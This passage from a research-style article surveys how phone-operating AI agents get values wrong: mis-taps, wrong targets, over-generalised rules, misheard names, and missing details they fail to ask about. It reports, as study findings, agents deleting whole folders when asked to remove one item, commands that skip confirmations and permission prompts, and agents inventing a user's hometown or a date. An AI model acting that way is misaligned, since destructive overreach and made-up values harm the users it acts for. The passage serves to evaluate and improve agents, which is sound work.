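| Grounding failure | Specified the right action but carried it out inaccurately, for example with imprecise coordinates | 105 | 35.2% |
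| Wrong target | Worked on the wrong file, column, slide or other piece of data | 40 | 12.7% |

The first two types roughly match a wrong choice and a miss. Agents recovered less often from a miss, even though they had already picked the right element, possibly because an agent that can't hit a small control the first time may fail again. GPT-5.1's results in the test support this explanation. It detected 33.9 percent of errors but completed only 16.5 percent of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake. Paired with a separate grounding model, Jedi-7B, it detected about as many errors (34.6 percent) but acted on them much better, completing 44.2 percent of the tasks.

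The difference between the first two rows is less certain than it looks, because one failure could have several labels. The 11 types have 518 labels, but these describe only 304 runs if each failed run appears in all four versions. The boundary between the types is also unclear. As an example of an incorrect UI element, Bu and colleagues show an agent that tried to set double line spacing in a document but repeatedly clicked the buttons beside the right one, which was a miss if judged by what the agent intended.

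The low figure for wrong targets is easier to explain. An agent that opens the wrong menu sees unexpected options, but one that edits the wrong file sees an ordinary file and a successful edit. A message sent to the wrong chat would also look successful, although Bu and colleagues did not test phones.

Delay also made recovery harder. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1 percent of tasks when it took over one step after the error and 33.5 percent when it took over five steps after. The extra steps had moved the computer further from the goal, and the agent inherited a history that recorded the mistake as progress. These models are now behind the best available, so the rates are probably out of date.

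### Estimating doubt before the tap

Catching a doubtful tap before making it would be better. Most grounding models return one point with no measure of uncertainty. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) estimates that uncertainty by asking the model for the same click ten times, with some randomness in its answers. The model is consistent if all ten points fall on one button, and uncertain if they fall on several.

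The method divides the screenshot into small squares and calculates the share of the ten clicks in each. It ignores any square whose share is 30 percent or less of the highest share. It then joins neighbouring remaining squares into regions. Each region's score, *S*, is its average share of clicks per square. The highest score is *S*<sub>1</sub>, the next highest is *S*<sub>2</sub>, and so on. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the proportions *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on.

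From these, the method computes three measures of uncertainty. The formulas below are for *M* regions, where *M* is at least two, and leave out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

- Ambiguity compares the two leading regions: 1 − (*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub>) / *S*<sub>1</sub>.
- Dispersion is the entropy of the proportions, scaled so that an even spread scores 1: −(*p*<sub>1</sub> log *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p<sub>M</sub>* log *p<sub>M</sub>*) / log *M*.
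- Concentration deficit is low when one region dominates: 1 − (*p*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *p<sub>M</sub>*²).

The final score is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.6 for concentration deficit and 0.2 for each of the others.

Suppose six of the ten clicks land in one square, on "Small", and four land in another, on "Medium". The scores are 0.6 and 0.4. Ambiguity is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 0.67. Dispersion is about 0.97, close to the maximum, because the split is nearly even. Concentration deficit is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.48. More lopsided splits give lower values:

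| Clicks in each region | Ambiguity | Dispersion | Concentration deficit | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 9 and 1, if both regions count | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

In practice, the method would discard the single click in the last row, because 0.1 is less than 30 percent of 0.9. With one region left, ambiguity would be 0.1 and concentration deficit would be zero. The dispersion formula would divide by log 1, which is zero, so a program has to treat this as a special case.

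The agent accepts a click if its score is at or below a threshold and otherwise sends the click to a stronger model. Wang and colleagues set the threshold with examples for which they know the right answer. For each possible threshold, they count the accepted clicks, *n*, and the wrong ones among them, *X*. They then calculate the highest true error rate that would still give *X* or fewer errors at least 5 percent of the time. They use this upper bound instead of the observed error rate, *X*/*n*, because a small sample may contain few errors by luck. If 20 of 100 accepted clicks are wrong, for example, the bound is about 28 percent. They choose the highest threshold whose bound is within the limit the user has set.

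The guarantee is that, with 95 percent confidence, the share of wrong clicks among those accepted will not exceed the limit. It applies to the accepted clicks as a group, so it can't show whether a particular tap on "Pay" is right, and it does not cover clicks passed to the stronger model. It also assumes that new screens resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which may not be true after an app is redesigned or on another person's phone.

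The bound also requires a threshold chosen in advance, but the method tries many thresholds and keeps the highest that passes. Trying many makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so a strict guarantee would need a correction. In tests on 100 random divisions of the data, the average error rate still stayed below the limit.

The error limits were high. In the best result, a small model called Holo1.5-7B handled the clicks for which its confidence was high and passed the rest to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Together they got 58.7 percent of clicks right, compared with 52.4 percent for Holo alone and 53.3 percent for Gemini alone, but the limit in that test allowed up to 34 percent of the accepted clicks to be wrong. With another model, GTA1-7B, the method could not meet any of the tested limits below 46 percent.

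One reason is that the test, ScreenSpot-Pro, is much harder than finding elements on a typical phone screen. Its 1,581 examples come from 23 professional desktop applications, with many small controls close together. *GroundAnything* has since reached 76 percent on it without passing any clicks to a second model. A stricter limit would probably be possible on phones, where models make fewer mistakes, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

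The method is also limited on any device because it measures only whether a model's clicks are consistent, and they can be consistently wrong. If an agent has decided to tap the shop's name instead of "Track package", all ten clicks may land on the shop's name. The method is therefore better suited to misses, and to instructions that fit several elements, than to wrong choices made before the grounding model runs.

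### Bypassing the screen

An agent can avoid wrong taps by using typed commands instead of tapping the screen. Android accepts these commands through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool. To delete a video, for example, an agent can list the files in a folder, delete one by name and list them again to check that it is gone. Gu and colleagues tested this approach with coding agents, which normally write and run software. The agents saw only text and had no special training for phones.

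On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 succeeded 71.8 percent of the time. The best of three screen-based agents that Gu and colleagues ran themselves reached 69.3 percent. On 117 longer tasks from MobileWorld, another test, the figures were 51.9 and 43.2 percent. Gu and colleagues also wrote 45 kinds of task designed to suit commands, such as deleting every file of a certain type. On these, the best command-based agent reached 68.9 percent and the best screen-based one 33.3 percent.

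This is weak evidence that commands are better in general. The strongest command-based agents used large commercial models, while the screen-based ones used much smaller open models, and no model attempted the tasks both ways. But the results show that an agent can complete many phone tasks without looking at the screen. The researchers found command-only solutions for 103 of the AndroidWorld tasks. Most of the others involved pictures, drawing or recording, which commands could not handle.

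Commands did remove some element errors. For example, a command that gives a file's exact name can't select the row next to it. When Gu and colleagues sorted the screen-based agents' failures on those 103 tasks, repeated taps on a list that had moved made up 5.3 percent, and the group with near-identical file names and first visible rows made up 4.5 percent.

The command-based agents also acted on the wrong target. In 20.7 percent of their failures, they wrote data to a place that the app did not read. For example, an agent added a text message to Android's standard message store, but the messaging app used its own store. A few agents deleted a whole folder or cleared an app's data when the task was to remove one item.

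Commands also remove some safeguards. A delete command can erase a file without the confirmation an app might require. Gu and colleagues warn that an agent that uses commands can read private data without the permission requests that ordinary apps must make. This makes the approach hard to offer on consumer phones in its present form.

An app's developer could instead provide functions for agents to call, such as one that orders a pizza with a given size and topping. The agent would then need neither the screen nor direct access to the app's files. Older voice assistants work in a similar way. Gu and colleagues did not test this approach.

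None of these methods corrects a wrong value. In 4.4 percent of their failures, the command-based agents misread a time or date condition, for example by entering a morning time as an afternoon one. Another 6.3 percent came mostly from guessing the number that an app uses internally for an option, such as "High" importance. The button on the screen would have shown the word "High", so bypassing the screen can add errors of this kind. A pizza-ordering function would still order a medium if the agent had wrongly concluded that the user wanted one.

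## Taking the wrong value from what the user said

A user can clearly ask for a small pizza and still get a large one, even if the agent taps every button it aims at. The speech software may have transcribed a word incorrectly, or the agent may have applied the right word to the wrong part of the order. The agent may also have followed a rule from an earlier order that did not fit this one.

### Over-generalisation and similar errors

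Even when the user has stated the value, an agent can go beyond what the user said or showed, which is called parameter over-generalisation. This happens in two main ways. The agent can include too many of the user's words, as VASTA did when it combined a pizza's size and type into one value. It can also apply a rule too broadly, for example by changing the shop when the user wanted to change only the pizza.

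Other errors can look similar. Suppose a user teaches an agent to order a small pepperoni pizza from one shop, and later says "order a large ham pizza":

| Error | What the agent orders | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Over-generalisation | A large ham pizza from another shop | The agent assumed that the shop could vary |
| Under-generalisation | A small pepperoni pizza from the same shop | The agent replayed the old values |
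| Mishearing | A large lamb pizza from the same shop | The speech software wrote "lamb" for "ham" |
| Misreading | A medium pizza with a large portion of ham | The agent had the right words but attached "large" to the ham |

Better speech recognition would prevent only the lamb pizza mistake. Correcting a wrong stored rule has a more lasting effect, because the agent would otherwise repeat the mistake every time it used the rule.

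With current agents, it is often hard to tell over-generalisation from misreading. SUGILITE and VASTA stored scripts, so a programmer could look up which parts of a task the software would vary. A language model may store no such record. If it orders extra ham, only repeated tests can show whether it misread one sentence or makes the same mistake regularly.

### One example fits many rules

Over-generalisation is hard to avoid because a single example fits many rules. In the pizza order, the size, the topping and the shop could each be fixed or free to vary, so the first order fits 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. If the range matters too, each part could be fixed, limited to the options on the screen, or open to anything the user names, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules.

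If the user's second example is a large ham pizza from the same shop, it shows that the size and topping can vary. That leaves two of the eight rules, or 12 of the 27, because it doesn't show whether the shop can vary too. One order from elsewhere would show that it can, but no number of orders from the same shop can prove that the user would object to another shop.

Developers therefore have to decide how cautious the software should be about changing values from a demonstration. If it keeps every value fixed until another example shows that it can vary, it will reuse old values or ask for more demonstrations. Letting every value vary requires less teaching, but the software may then change values the user wanted to keep.

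SUGILITE varied only the parts of a task that the user had both mentioned and tapped, and it took the alternatives from the same menu. Li and colleagues describe how it also used these menus to choose between scripts, so that "order a cup of latte" ran a Starbucks script and "order a cheese pizza" ran one for Papa John's. The shop stayed fixed because the user had demonstrated the task in that shop's app. This suits a regular customer of Papa John's, but not someone who opened the app only because it had a discount that day.

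Single words raise the same problem. *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (Li, Radensky and colleagues, 2019) introduced PUMICE, an extension of SUGILITE that learns rules with conditions. In the paper's example, a user says "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino" and explains that "hot" means above 85 degrees Fahrenheit. Later the user says "if the oven is hot, start the cook timer". With the old threshold, the timer would start when the oven was barely warm. PUMICE asks the user whether "hot" means the same thing here, and the user can set a new threshold of 400 degrees.

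### How stated values go wrong

An agent has to decide which of the user's words make up a value. VASTA mostly took too many words, but taking too few can also change an order. If the agent drops the first word of "Iced Espresso", it may find a hot drink on the same menu.

The agent has to match each value to the right parameter. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration in GUI-Based Interactive Task Learning Agents* (2020) gives the example "Show me Singapore Airlines flights to London", where software might take "Singapore" as the departure city. An agent can also find two correct values and swap them. If a user asks for a ride from home to the airport, a swap sends the car to pick them up at the airport. Both addresses are valid in either field, so checking that they are valid won't catch the mistake.

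An agent has to match the name a user says to a particular person. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (van Dam, 2025) gives the example of "Robert" heard as "Robin". If the user has no contact called Robin, the search fails and the user finds out, but if there is one, the agent can send money or a message to the wrong person without any error appearing.

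Approximate matching can cause this error even when the transcript is right. VASTA, for example, accepted matches with a similarity score of about 0.8 or higher. If the score is one minus the number of changed letters divided by the length of the longer name, software with this threshold would reject "Robin" as a match for "Robert" (0.5) but accept "Christine" as a match for "Christina" (0.89). If the user says "Christina" and Christine comes first in the list, the software may accept Christine before it reaches Christina.

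A model can't work out a relative date unless it knows today's date. On Monday, December 7, 2026, for example, "Friday next week" means December 18. Vu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GPTVoiceTasker*, tested a phone agent built on GPT-4 with the request "Check the schedule for Friday next week". The agent opened the right app but could not select the day, because the prompt did not include the current date. That failure was visible, but a model that assumed some other date could have shown the schedule for the wrong Friday, which would have looked like a normal answer.

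Including the date in the prompt, as Vu and colleagues suggest, fixes this case. It would not settle what "next Friday" means, because on that Monday some people would use it for December 11 and others for December 18.

People also correct themselves as they speak. If a user asks for "a large, no, a small pepperoni pizza", the agent has to discard the first size. In *Automatic Detection and Correction of Repairs in Human-computer Dialog*, Shriberg, Bear and Dowding (2004) analysed 607 sentences containing such corrections, from a collection of 10,718 that people had spoken to computers, or about one in 18. To find the corrections, the researchers combined word patterns, grammar and meaning with the sound of the speech. An agent that receives only a transcript can't use clues from the sound, such as a pause before "no".

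A correction can also come after the agent has begun to act. Suppose a user asks to send 50 euros to a friend and then says "No, 40". If the agent treats this as a new request, it may send 90 euros in total. Van Dam's design uses a parameter called *isNewTransfer* to distinguish a new transfer from a change to the current one.

An agent can understand a value and still fail to enter all of it. GPTVoiceTasker saved its route through an app and reused it for similar requests. It struggled when the saved alarm was for 7:00 and the user asked for 7:30, because the minutes were a separate element on the screen and choosing them took an extra step. Vu and colleagues do not say whether the agent stopped or set the alarm for 7:00. Setting it for 7:00 would be under-generalisation, because the agent would have kept the minutes from the earlier request.

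### Failures in everyday speech

Most of these examples come from researchers' own test requests. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses speech collected from more than 500 people, most of them aged 60 to 90, who used a German-language assistant on a smartwatch. Over six months, about 6 to 7 percent of all requests triggered a fallback, meaning the assistant's confidence in its best interpretation was below a set threshold.

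After removing duplicates, replies within a conversation and empty recordings, the researchers had 3,030 utterances. About 71 percent, such as background conversation, were not meant for the assistant. Of the other 892 utterances, 731 were clear requests for something the assistant could do, and only 58 were unclear or contained several requests at once, so the users' wording was rarely the problem. In one failure, the speech software wrote "Tasten" (buttons) when the user had said "Tassen" (cups). In others, users changed their minds mid-command.

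The fallback rate leaves out cases where the assistant was confident and wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the assistant gets a value wrong. A transcript that makes no sense is likely to trigger a fallback, but one that replaces Robert with Robin still makes sense, so the assistant might act on it and the error would never enter the collection. If an agent can send money, these missing cases are more serious than the fallbacks, because the agent could pay the wrong person.

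### How earlier systems narrowed the rule

The simplest way to rule out wrong rules is to ask the user for more examples. But *APPINITE* (Li, Labutov and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier findings that users are unlikely to give more than a few, and that untrained users tend to choose examples too similar to be useful. Researchers therefore looked for ways to get more information from a single demonstration.

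*HILC* (Intharah, Turmukhambetov and Brostow, 2018), short for "Help, It Looks Confusing", describes a desktop system that recorded a task and then asked the user follow-up questions about it. The system searched the screen for places that looked like the one the user had clicked. If it found any, it asked the user to mark a landmark near the right one, such as the name of a spreadsheet column. For repeated tasks, it asked for a few examples of the items to include, then showed which others it would pick so that the user could correct the selection. This helps establish how many items the user meant, such as one PDF file or every PDF in the folder.

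Seven people tried HILC and an older recorder, Sikuli Slides, on three tasks without repetition. HILC learned all three. The hardest was logging in to another device using details from a spreadsheet, which took users about 40 seconds to demonstrate and four minutes to refine what HILC had learned. Sikuli Slides could not learn this task because it did not record keyboard shortcuts or right clicks, so the comparison is weak evidence that asking users questions helps. HILC also did not handle spoken values.

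APPINITE, another extension of SUGILITE, asked users to explain ambiguous taps in words. When a user tapped a restaurant in a list, APPINITE delayed sending the tap to the app so that the list stayed on screen, then asked why the user had chosen that restaurant. If the answer fitted two restaurants, APPINITE highlighted both and asked how the right one differed. It did not ask about taps with an obvious description, such as opening the OpenTable app.

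Two studies tested whether this was practical. In the first, 45 people did tasks on a simulated phone and wrote down the reasons for their actions. The researchers discarded 32 percent of the responses as irrelevant or careless. Of the remaining descriptions, 88 percent gave reasons that would help software generalise, and this rose to 100 percent among people who had seen detailed instructions and examples. But only about 18 percent of all the statements used a general description, such as "the highest rated film", instead of a fixed label. Many steps don't need a general description, but software probably can't rely on users to give one at every step.

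In the second study, six people explained taps in 20 situations each, and APPINITE formed the intended rule on the first try in 106 of 120 cases. Rewording fixed the rest. But the experimenter had pointed to the feature each participant should mention, such as the price. The result shows that APPINITE could interpret an explanation, but not that people can work out their own rule, which may be harder when they picked a restaurant for several reasons at once.

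PUMICE extended this approach to vague words by asking users to define each word it had no definition for. It could also ask users to clarify part of a sentence that its parser could not interpret with confidence, such as "the rating is better than 2", which could mean above or below 2 depending on the scale. A lab study with ten people found that users with little or no programming experience could teach PUMICE four tasks, but the study did not compare it with another system.

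An earlier study for PUMICE suggests that software can also prevent some vague requests. The researchers asked 58 people how they would tell an agent to do something under certain conditions, such as playing different music at different times of day. Of those who saw no app, 33 percent used vague terms such as "daytime". Of those who saw a screenshot with the relevant information marked, only 9 percent did, and the rest gave definite conditions such as "before 7 pm". A screenshot would not help someone who is talking to a phone in their pocket.

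SOVITE, a later interface for SUGILITE, showed the app's screen after the request instead of before it. According to Li and colleagues, it displayed a screenshot of where the value would go, highlighted the value and asked whether it was correct. The user could drag the highlight from "Espresso" to "Iced Espresso", or drag one address onto another to swap them. For typed values, the user could move the boundaries of the selected words. The user did not have to guess why the agent had failed or how to rephrase the request.

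In a 2020 test, ten people each saw seven requests with SOVITE's interpretations, six of which were wrong. They found and fixed 57 of the 60 errors. Two of the three missed errors were in a ride with its start and destination swapped. One participant had seen both "home" and "airport" on the screen but had not checked which was which. The participants knew they were supposed to look for errors, so people might miss more in daily use.

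### New values on a saved route

Language models took over much of this work. To reuse a saved route, GPTVoiceTasker used GPT-4 to find the words in the old request that could change and replace them with words from the new one. If the saved route typed "sushi" into a food delivery app, a request for spaghetti would run the same route but type "spaghetti". The user did not have to mark the parameter or demonstrate anything.

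Vu and colleagues tested this on 75 saved tasks, 15 in each of five categories. They ran each task with a paraphrase of the saved request, and again with one value changed, such as "restaurant" for "supermarket". GPTVoiceTasker completed 82.7 percent of the paraphrased requests and 72.0 percent of those with a new value:

| Category | Paraphrase only | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
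| Music | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Alarms | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Weather | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Directions and maps | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| All | 62 of 75 | 54 of 75 |

Requests with new values did worse in every category, but the total difference is only eight tasks, which could be due to chance. The 28 percent of failures were not all wrong values, because some came from pop-up advertisements and unfamiliar screen elements, which also affected the paraphrased requests. A run counted as a success if the agent opened the desired feature, which is a looser test than checking every detail of the result.

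GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates are out of date. The failure with 7:30 may persist in newer models, because the saved route caused it, not the model's grasp of English. A better model would still set the wrong time if the software made it follow a route with no step for the minutes. To avoid this, the agent has to detect that the new value needs a different route.

An agent can learn which parts of a task vary without asking the user. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2023) built AutoTask, an agent that tried out routes through an app and went back when one failed. After carrying out "import contacts from contacts.vcf", it could store the working route and the fact that the task needs a file name. For a later request, it replayed the route with the new file name. Pan and colleagues criticise SOVITE and similar systems for relying on extra input from users.

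But trial and error can correct only mistakes that show up on the screen. AutoTask first tapped "Add", saw a form for entering one contact by hand, and went back. If it had chosen the wrong contacts file, the import could have worked, and nothing on the screen would have prompted it to go back.

### Wrong values in function calls

Van Dam proposes that apps offer functions for a language model to call. The app lists each function's parameters, and the model supplies their values. A function for bank transfers might take a recipient and an amount. The model then does not have to follow a route recorded for a different value, and the function can reject a value of the wrong type, such as a name in place of an amount.

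A validity check can't catch a valid argument that the user did not mean. "Robin" is as acceptable a recipient as "Robert", and 50 euros is as acceptable as 40. Van Dam also gives the request "Transfer 40 euros to each David and Sarah". Most banking apps can't do this as a single transfer, so the agent has to make two transfers of 40 euros. If it overlooks "each", it might send 20 euros to each person, and the bank would accept both payments.

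The command-based agents that Gu and colleagues tested misread some times and dates, even though they bypassed the screen and received their tasks as text. An agent that takes spoken instructions can make the same mistakes, and the transcript it reads may also be wrong.

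## Filling in values the user never gave

When a user orders a pizza without specifying the crust, the agent has to ask the user or choose one itself. An inferred value is one the agent supplies because the user did not state it. Even a perfect transcript of the user's words can't show whether an inferred value is right, because the user never mentioned it.

An agent doesn't have to infer a missing value that it can look up, such as today's date, but agents don't always check. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the agents asked to schedule a lunch for tomorrow either made up a date or never checked the time.

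### Four sources for a missing value

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "order a burger meal", which leaves open the burger, the side and the drink. An agent could take these from the app's defaults, the user's past behaviour or general knowledge of what people want, or it could invent them.

A default is a value that the app has already selected, such as a medium cola. An agent can reasonably accept it if the user doesn't mind which drink comes with the meal. However, a user ordering by hand would see the cola and could change it, but may never learn there was a choice if the agent accepts it silently. The default is also poor evidence of what this user wants, because the restaurant set it for all its customers.

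Past behaviour is evidence about the particular user. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The user has referred to a habit, so the agent can rightly take the restaurant from past reservations. But the time and the number of guests depend on tomorrow's plans, and a history of tables for two can't show that four people are coming. An agent could also reasonably repeat a burger meal that the user has ordered every Friday for months, but if the user has ordered it only twice, or is now ordering for a child, the agent would be guessing.

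Even a user's steady habits can lead an agent to fill in the wrong value. Ning and colleagues expect the agent to follow the request when a rider who normally chooses cheap cars asks for a premium one, and to follow the recent trend when a traveller who mostly sat by the window has recently chosen only aisle seats. If the usual option is unavailable, they expect the agent to tell the user, and to accept a substitute only if the user's preferences allow one.

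An agent can often work out from general knowledge what kind of action a request calls for. For example, someone who complains that the screen is too dark wants it brighter. But general knowledge is much weaker evidence about a user's tastes. Suppose 60 percent of customers choose the most popular burger, 60 percent the most popular side and 60 percent the most popular drink, and that these choices are independent. An agent that always picks the most popular items would get the whole meal right for only about 22 percent (0.6³) of customers.

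Invention means supplying a value without any evidence. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a user asked for the driving distance to Tianjin "from my hometown", and the agent entered Shanghai without asking. An agent can never fairly treat a fact about the user as a choice left to it, because the user knows the fact and the agent doesn't. But if the user says any burger will do, the agent can pick freely, because the user has handed over that choice.

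Some choices may be wrong to infer even with good evidence. Sun and colleagues excluded tasks that required an agent to like or comment on something the user had not yet seen. They argue that users would not authorise an agent to express their feelings about it.

### Three notes that turn out to be four

*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes an instruction to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that holds four. The user may want all four deleted, or only three, in which case the agent needs to know which note to keep.

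The app has no default for this, and the user's history would help only if the user regularly empties the folder. General knowledge favours deleting all four notes, because people miscount. But the user may have forgotten the fourth note, or added it after counting, and may want to keep it. If the agent picks three notes to delete, it is inventing the choice. It is safest to tell the user there are four notes and ask what to do.

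Gong and colleagues also require this. Their test includes 22 tasks where the request conflicts with what is on the phone. One asks for a black colour theme in an app that doesn't offer one, so an agent that chose the nearest colour would replace a value the user had stated. An AI judge compares the agent's explanation of the conflict with a reference answer, and fails any agent that claims to have done the task.

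The best of nine agents, MAI-UI-8B, passed three of the 22 tasks. The average pass rate was about 5 percent (the paper gives 4.0, which apparently leaves out MAI-UI-8B). Gemini 3 Pro passed one task and GPT-5.1 passed none.

Gemini 3 Pro did much better on 16 vague requests, scoring 56.3 percent. In one, the user wants to extract a zip file but doesn't name an app, so the agent can find a suitable one itself. The two groups of tasks differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that this model was better at filling gaps than at noticing when not to fill them.

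### How AmbiBench measures what is missing

AmbiBench has 240 tasks in 25 apps. Sun and colleagues began with a full list of what the user wants, then wrote requests that reveal more or less of it. The list can contain three kinds of requirement:

- An anchor requirement is the main object, which determines what the task is, such as a Filet-O-Fish Meal.
- An explicit constraint is a choice that the app displays and the user has to make, such as a medium Coke Zero.
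- An implicit preference is a setting that the app tucks away and fills with a default, such as whether the drink has ice.

The requests come in four levels of clarity:

| Level | What the request contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Every requirement, and the steps to take in the app | Search the menu for the meal, pick the drink, open "Customize", choose no ice, and pay |
| Standard | Every requirement, but no steps | Order the meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice |
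| Incomplete | The anchor, but not all the other requirements | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app" |
| Ambiguous | A general goal without the anchor | "Order a hamburger meal" |

Sun and colleagues define the gap, *G*, as the requirements that the request leaves out:

*G* = *U<sub>gt</sub>* ∖ *S*(*I<sub>obs</sub>*)

Here *U<sub>gt</sub>* is the set of everything the user wants, *I<sub>obs</sub>* is the request the agent receives, and *S*(*I<sub>obs</sub>*) is the set of requirements stated in it. The symbol ∖ means "without". In the McDonald's example, the user wants the meal, Coke Zero and no ice. The incomplete request states only the meal, so the gap contains the other two requirements. With the ambiguous request, the gap contains all three. The gap is empty for detailed and standard requests.

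A language model, GPT-5, plays the user and has the full list of requirements. If the agent asks about a missing requirement, the simulated user gives the answer. If the list doesn't cover the question, it replies that it has no preference. It refuses to help with routine decisions, such as whether to tap a button. Sun and colleagues fix the simulated user's choices in advance, but real users may not have decided everything beforehand. For example, someone might not have thought about a drink before seeing the menu.

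### Agents that could not ask, and agents that did not

AutoGLM, a model trained to operate phones, completed 65.2 percent of the detailed tasks and none of the ambiguous ones. It could not ask the user questions, and neither could two other agents in the test, AppAgent and MobileAgentV2.

The agents that could ask the user seldom did so usefully. On average, Qwen3-VL-8B obtained only 2.4 percent of the missing requirements by asking, and UI-TARS-7B obtained 12.0 percent. Sun and colleagues write that Qwen3-VL-8B had no willingness to ask, although its score implies that it asked at least occasionally. The best result was 17.7 percent, from a version of the Fairy agent that planned with GPT-4o and carried out the plan with Gemini 3 Flash.

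This version of Fairy succeeded on 26.2 percent of the incomplete tasks. The published figures are consistent with 42 such tasks, which would mean 11 successes. The researchers then reran the successful tasks without letting Fairy ask questions, and it failed all of them. Some drop was likely because they reran only tasks that Fairy had already completed, but a drop to zero is strong evidence that its questions mattered.

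The zeros are partly due to how Sun and colleagues designed the test. They set every value that a request might omit to something other than the app's default, so if the app preselects Coke, the simulated user wants Coke Zero. An agent therefore can't pass by accepting the defaults. In daily use, however, the default would sometimes be what the user wanted. AmbiBench is a good test of whether an agent can discover a hidden preference, but it can't show how often an agent that doesn't ask would disappoint a real customer.

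An agent could satisfy many of the individual requirements at a given level of clarity without completing any tasks. Across all levels, MobileAgentV2 satisfied 33.8 percent of requirements on average but completed 20.4 percent of tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute the high partial scores on unclear requests to the agents guessing from general knowledge.

Guessing only partly explains the partial scores on incomplete requests, because the request already states the anchor. An agent told to order a Filet-O-Fish Meal meets one of the three requirements, and scores 33 percent, by following the instruction and adding an ordinary Coke with ice. If the request were only "order a hamburger meal", the agent would have to guess the Filet-O-Fish to get the same score. The customer gets the wrong drink in both cases, so partial scores can make an agent look more useful than it is.

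### Do newer models ask?

The models in AmbiBench date from 2024 and 2025. MobileWorld tested some larger models from 2025. For each of its 45 interactive tasks, people wrote a complete request, removed an essential detail and checked that the agent could not find it on the phone. One request is to email Kevin, whose address is not in the contacts or the email app, so the agent can get it only from a simulated user.

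Kong and colleagues paired each of three general models with the same grounding model:

| Model | Success on ordinary phone tasks | Success on interactive tasks | Questions per interactive task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 62.2% | 1.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% | 37.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 24.4% | 0.36 |

Gemini 3 Pro asked the user too few questions. It was narrowly the best model at ordinary tasks but clearly the worst at interactive ones, so operating the phone was probably not its main weakness. Asking more was not enough by itself, since Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS, a model built for operating screens, asked 1.22 questions per task and succeeded in only 32.4 percent of them.

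Some agents completed tasks without asking the user anything. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, asked no questions and completed three of the 45 interactive tasks (6.7 percent). It must have guessed the missing details correctly or found a way around them.

Scores on MobileWorld's ordinary tasks have since risen sharply. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives 82.1 percent for its 27-billion-parameter model and 70.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these scores exclude the interactive tasks, so they don't show whether the models have become better at asking. The report also introduces MobileWorld-Real, a test on working phones in which some requests lack necessary details. The best agent on this test succeeded in 92.2 percent of runs, but that figure combines complete and incomplete requests.

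iPrefBench, from October 2026, has more direct evidence on recent models. Ning and colleagues filled 26 apps on a simulated iPhone with the data of one fictional user and gave the agents a history of 3,051 past events. The 130 requests all leave something out. The researchers labelled each missing detail as either inferable from the history or known only to the user, a distinction that they say earlier tests such as KnowU-Bench did not make. The agent could put questions to a simulated user, who answered only what it asked.

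The results for four of the seven models were:

| Model | Whole task right | Required operations done | Inferable values right | User-only values right | User-only details asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% |

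An operation, such as making a restaurant reservation, counts as completed even if the agent picks the wrong restaurant or time. Claude Opus 5 completed over 90 percent of the operations but got every detail right in fewer than half of the tasks, so its failures came mostly from wrong values. It asked for less than half of the information that only the user could provide, and no other model asked for more.

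Claude Opus 5 got about a quarter of the inferable values wrong, even though it had the history that supported the correct ones.

Kimi K3 got 39.3 percent of the user-only values right but asked for only 15.9 percent of them. Ning and colleagues average the two figures differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many correct values were lucky guesses. They tried to choose values that differed from the app's defaults, so the model is less likely to have got them right by accepting defaults.

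The models sometimes asked unnecessary questions. Depending on the model, 60 to 77 percent of their requests for information were for a new detail that only the user knew. The rest were repeated, irrelevant or about something already in the history.

### How older adults phrase their requests

Researchers made the requests in AmbiBench and MobileWorld incomplete on purpose. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 249 requests from interviews with 28 people in China aged 59 to 84. They described what they did on their phones and what they would like an agent to do, without seeing sample requests.

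Fewer than one request in five was clear and explicit. About 38 percent had a clear goal but lacked a necessary detail. Another 19 percent were indirect, meaning the speaker described a problem instead of asking for an action, as in "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." Almost 13 percent were ambiguous because they relied on words such as "this", as in "Add this number to the blacklist". The remaining 12 percent contained hesitations, repetitions or corrections.

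An agent can use general knowledge to infer that a user who says they can't hear wants the volume raised. If the user refers to "this number", the agent may find it on the screen. But if a request lacks a recipient or an amount, the agent may not be able to get it from either source.

The best of nine models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 49.8 percent of the tasks. To find out how much the wording mattered, Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 of the requests as short, explicit instructions and ran two models on both versions:

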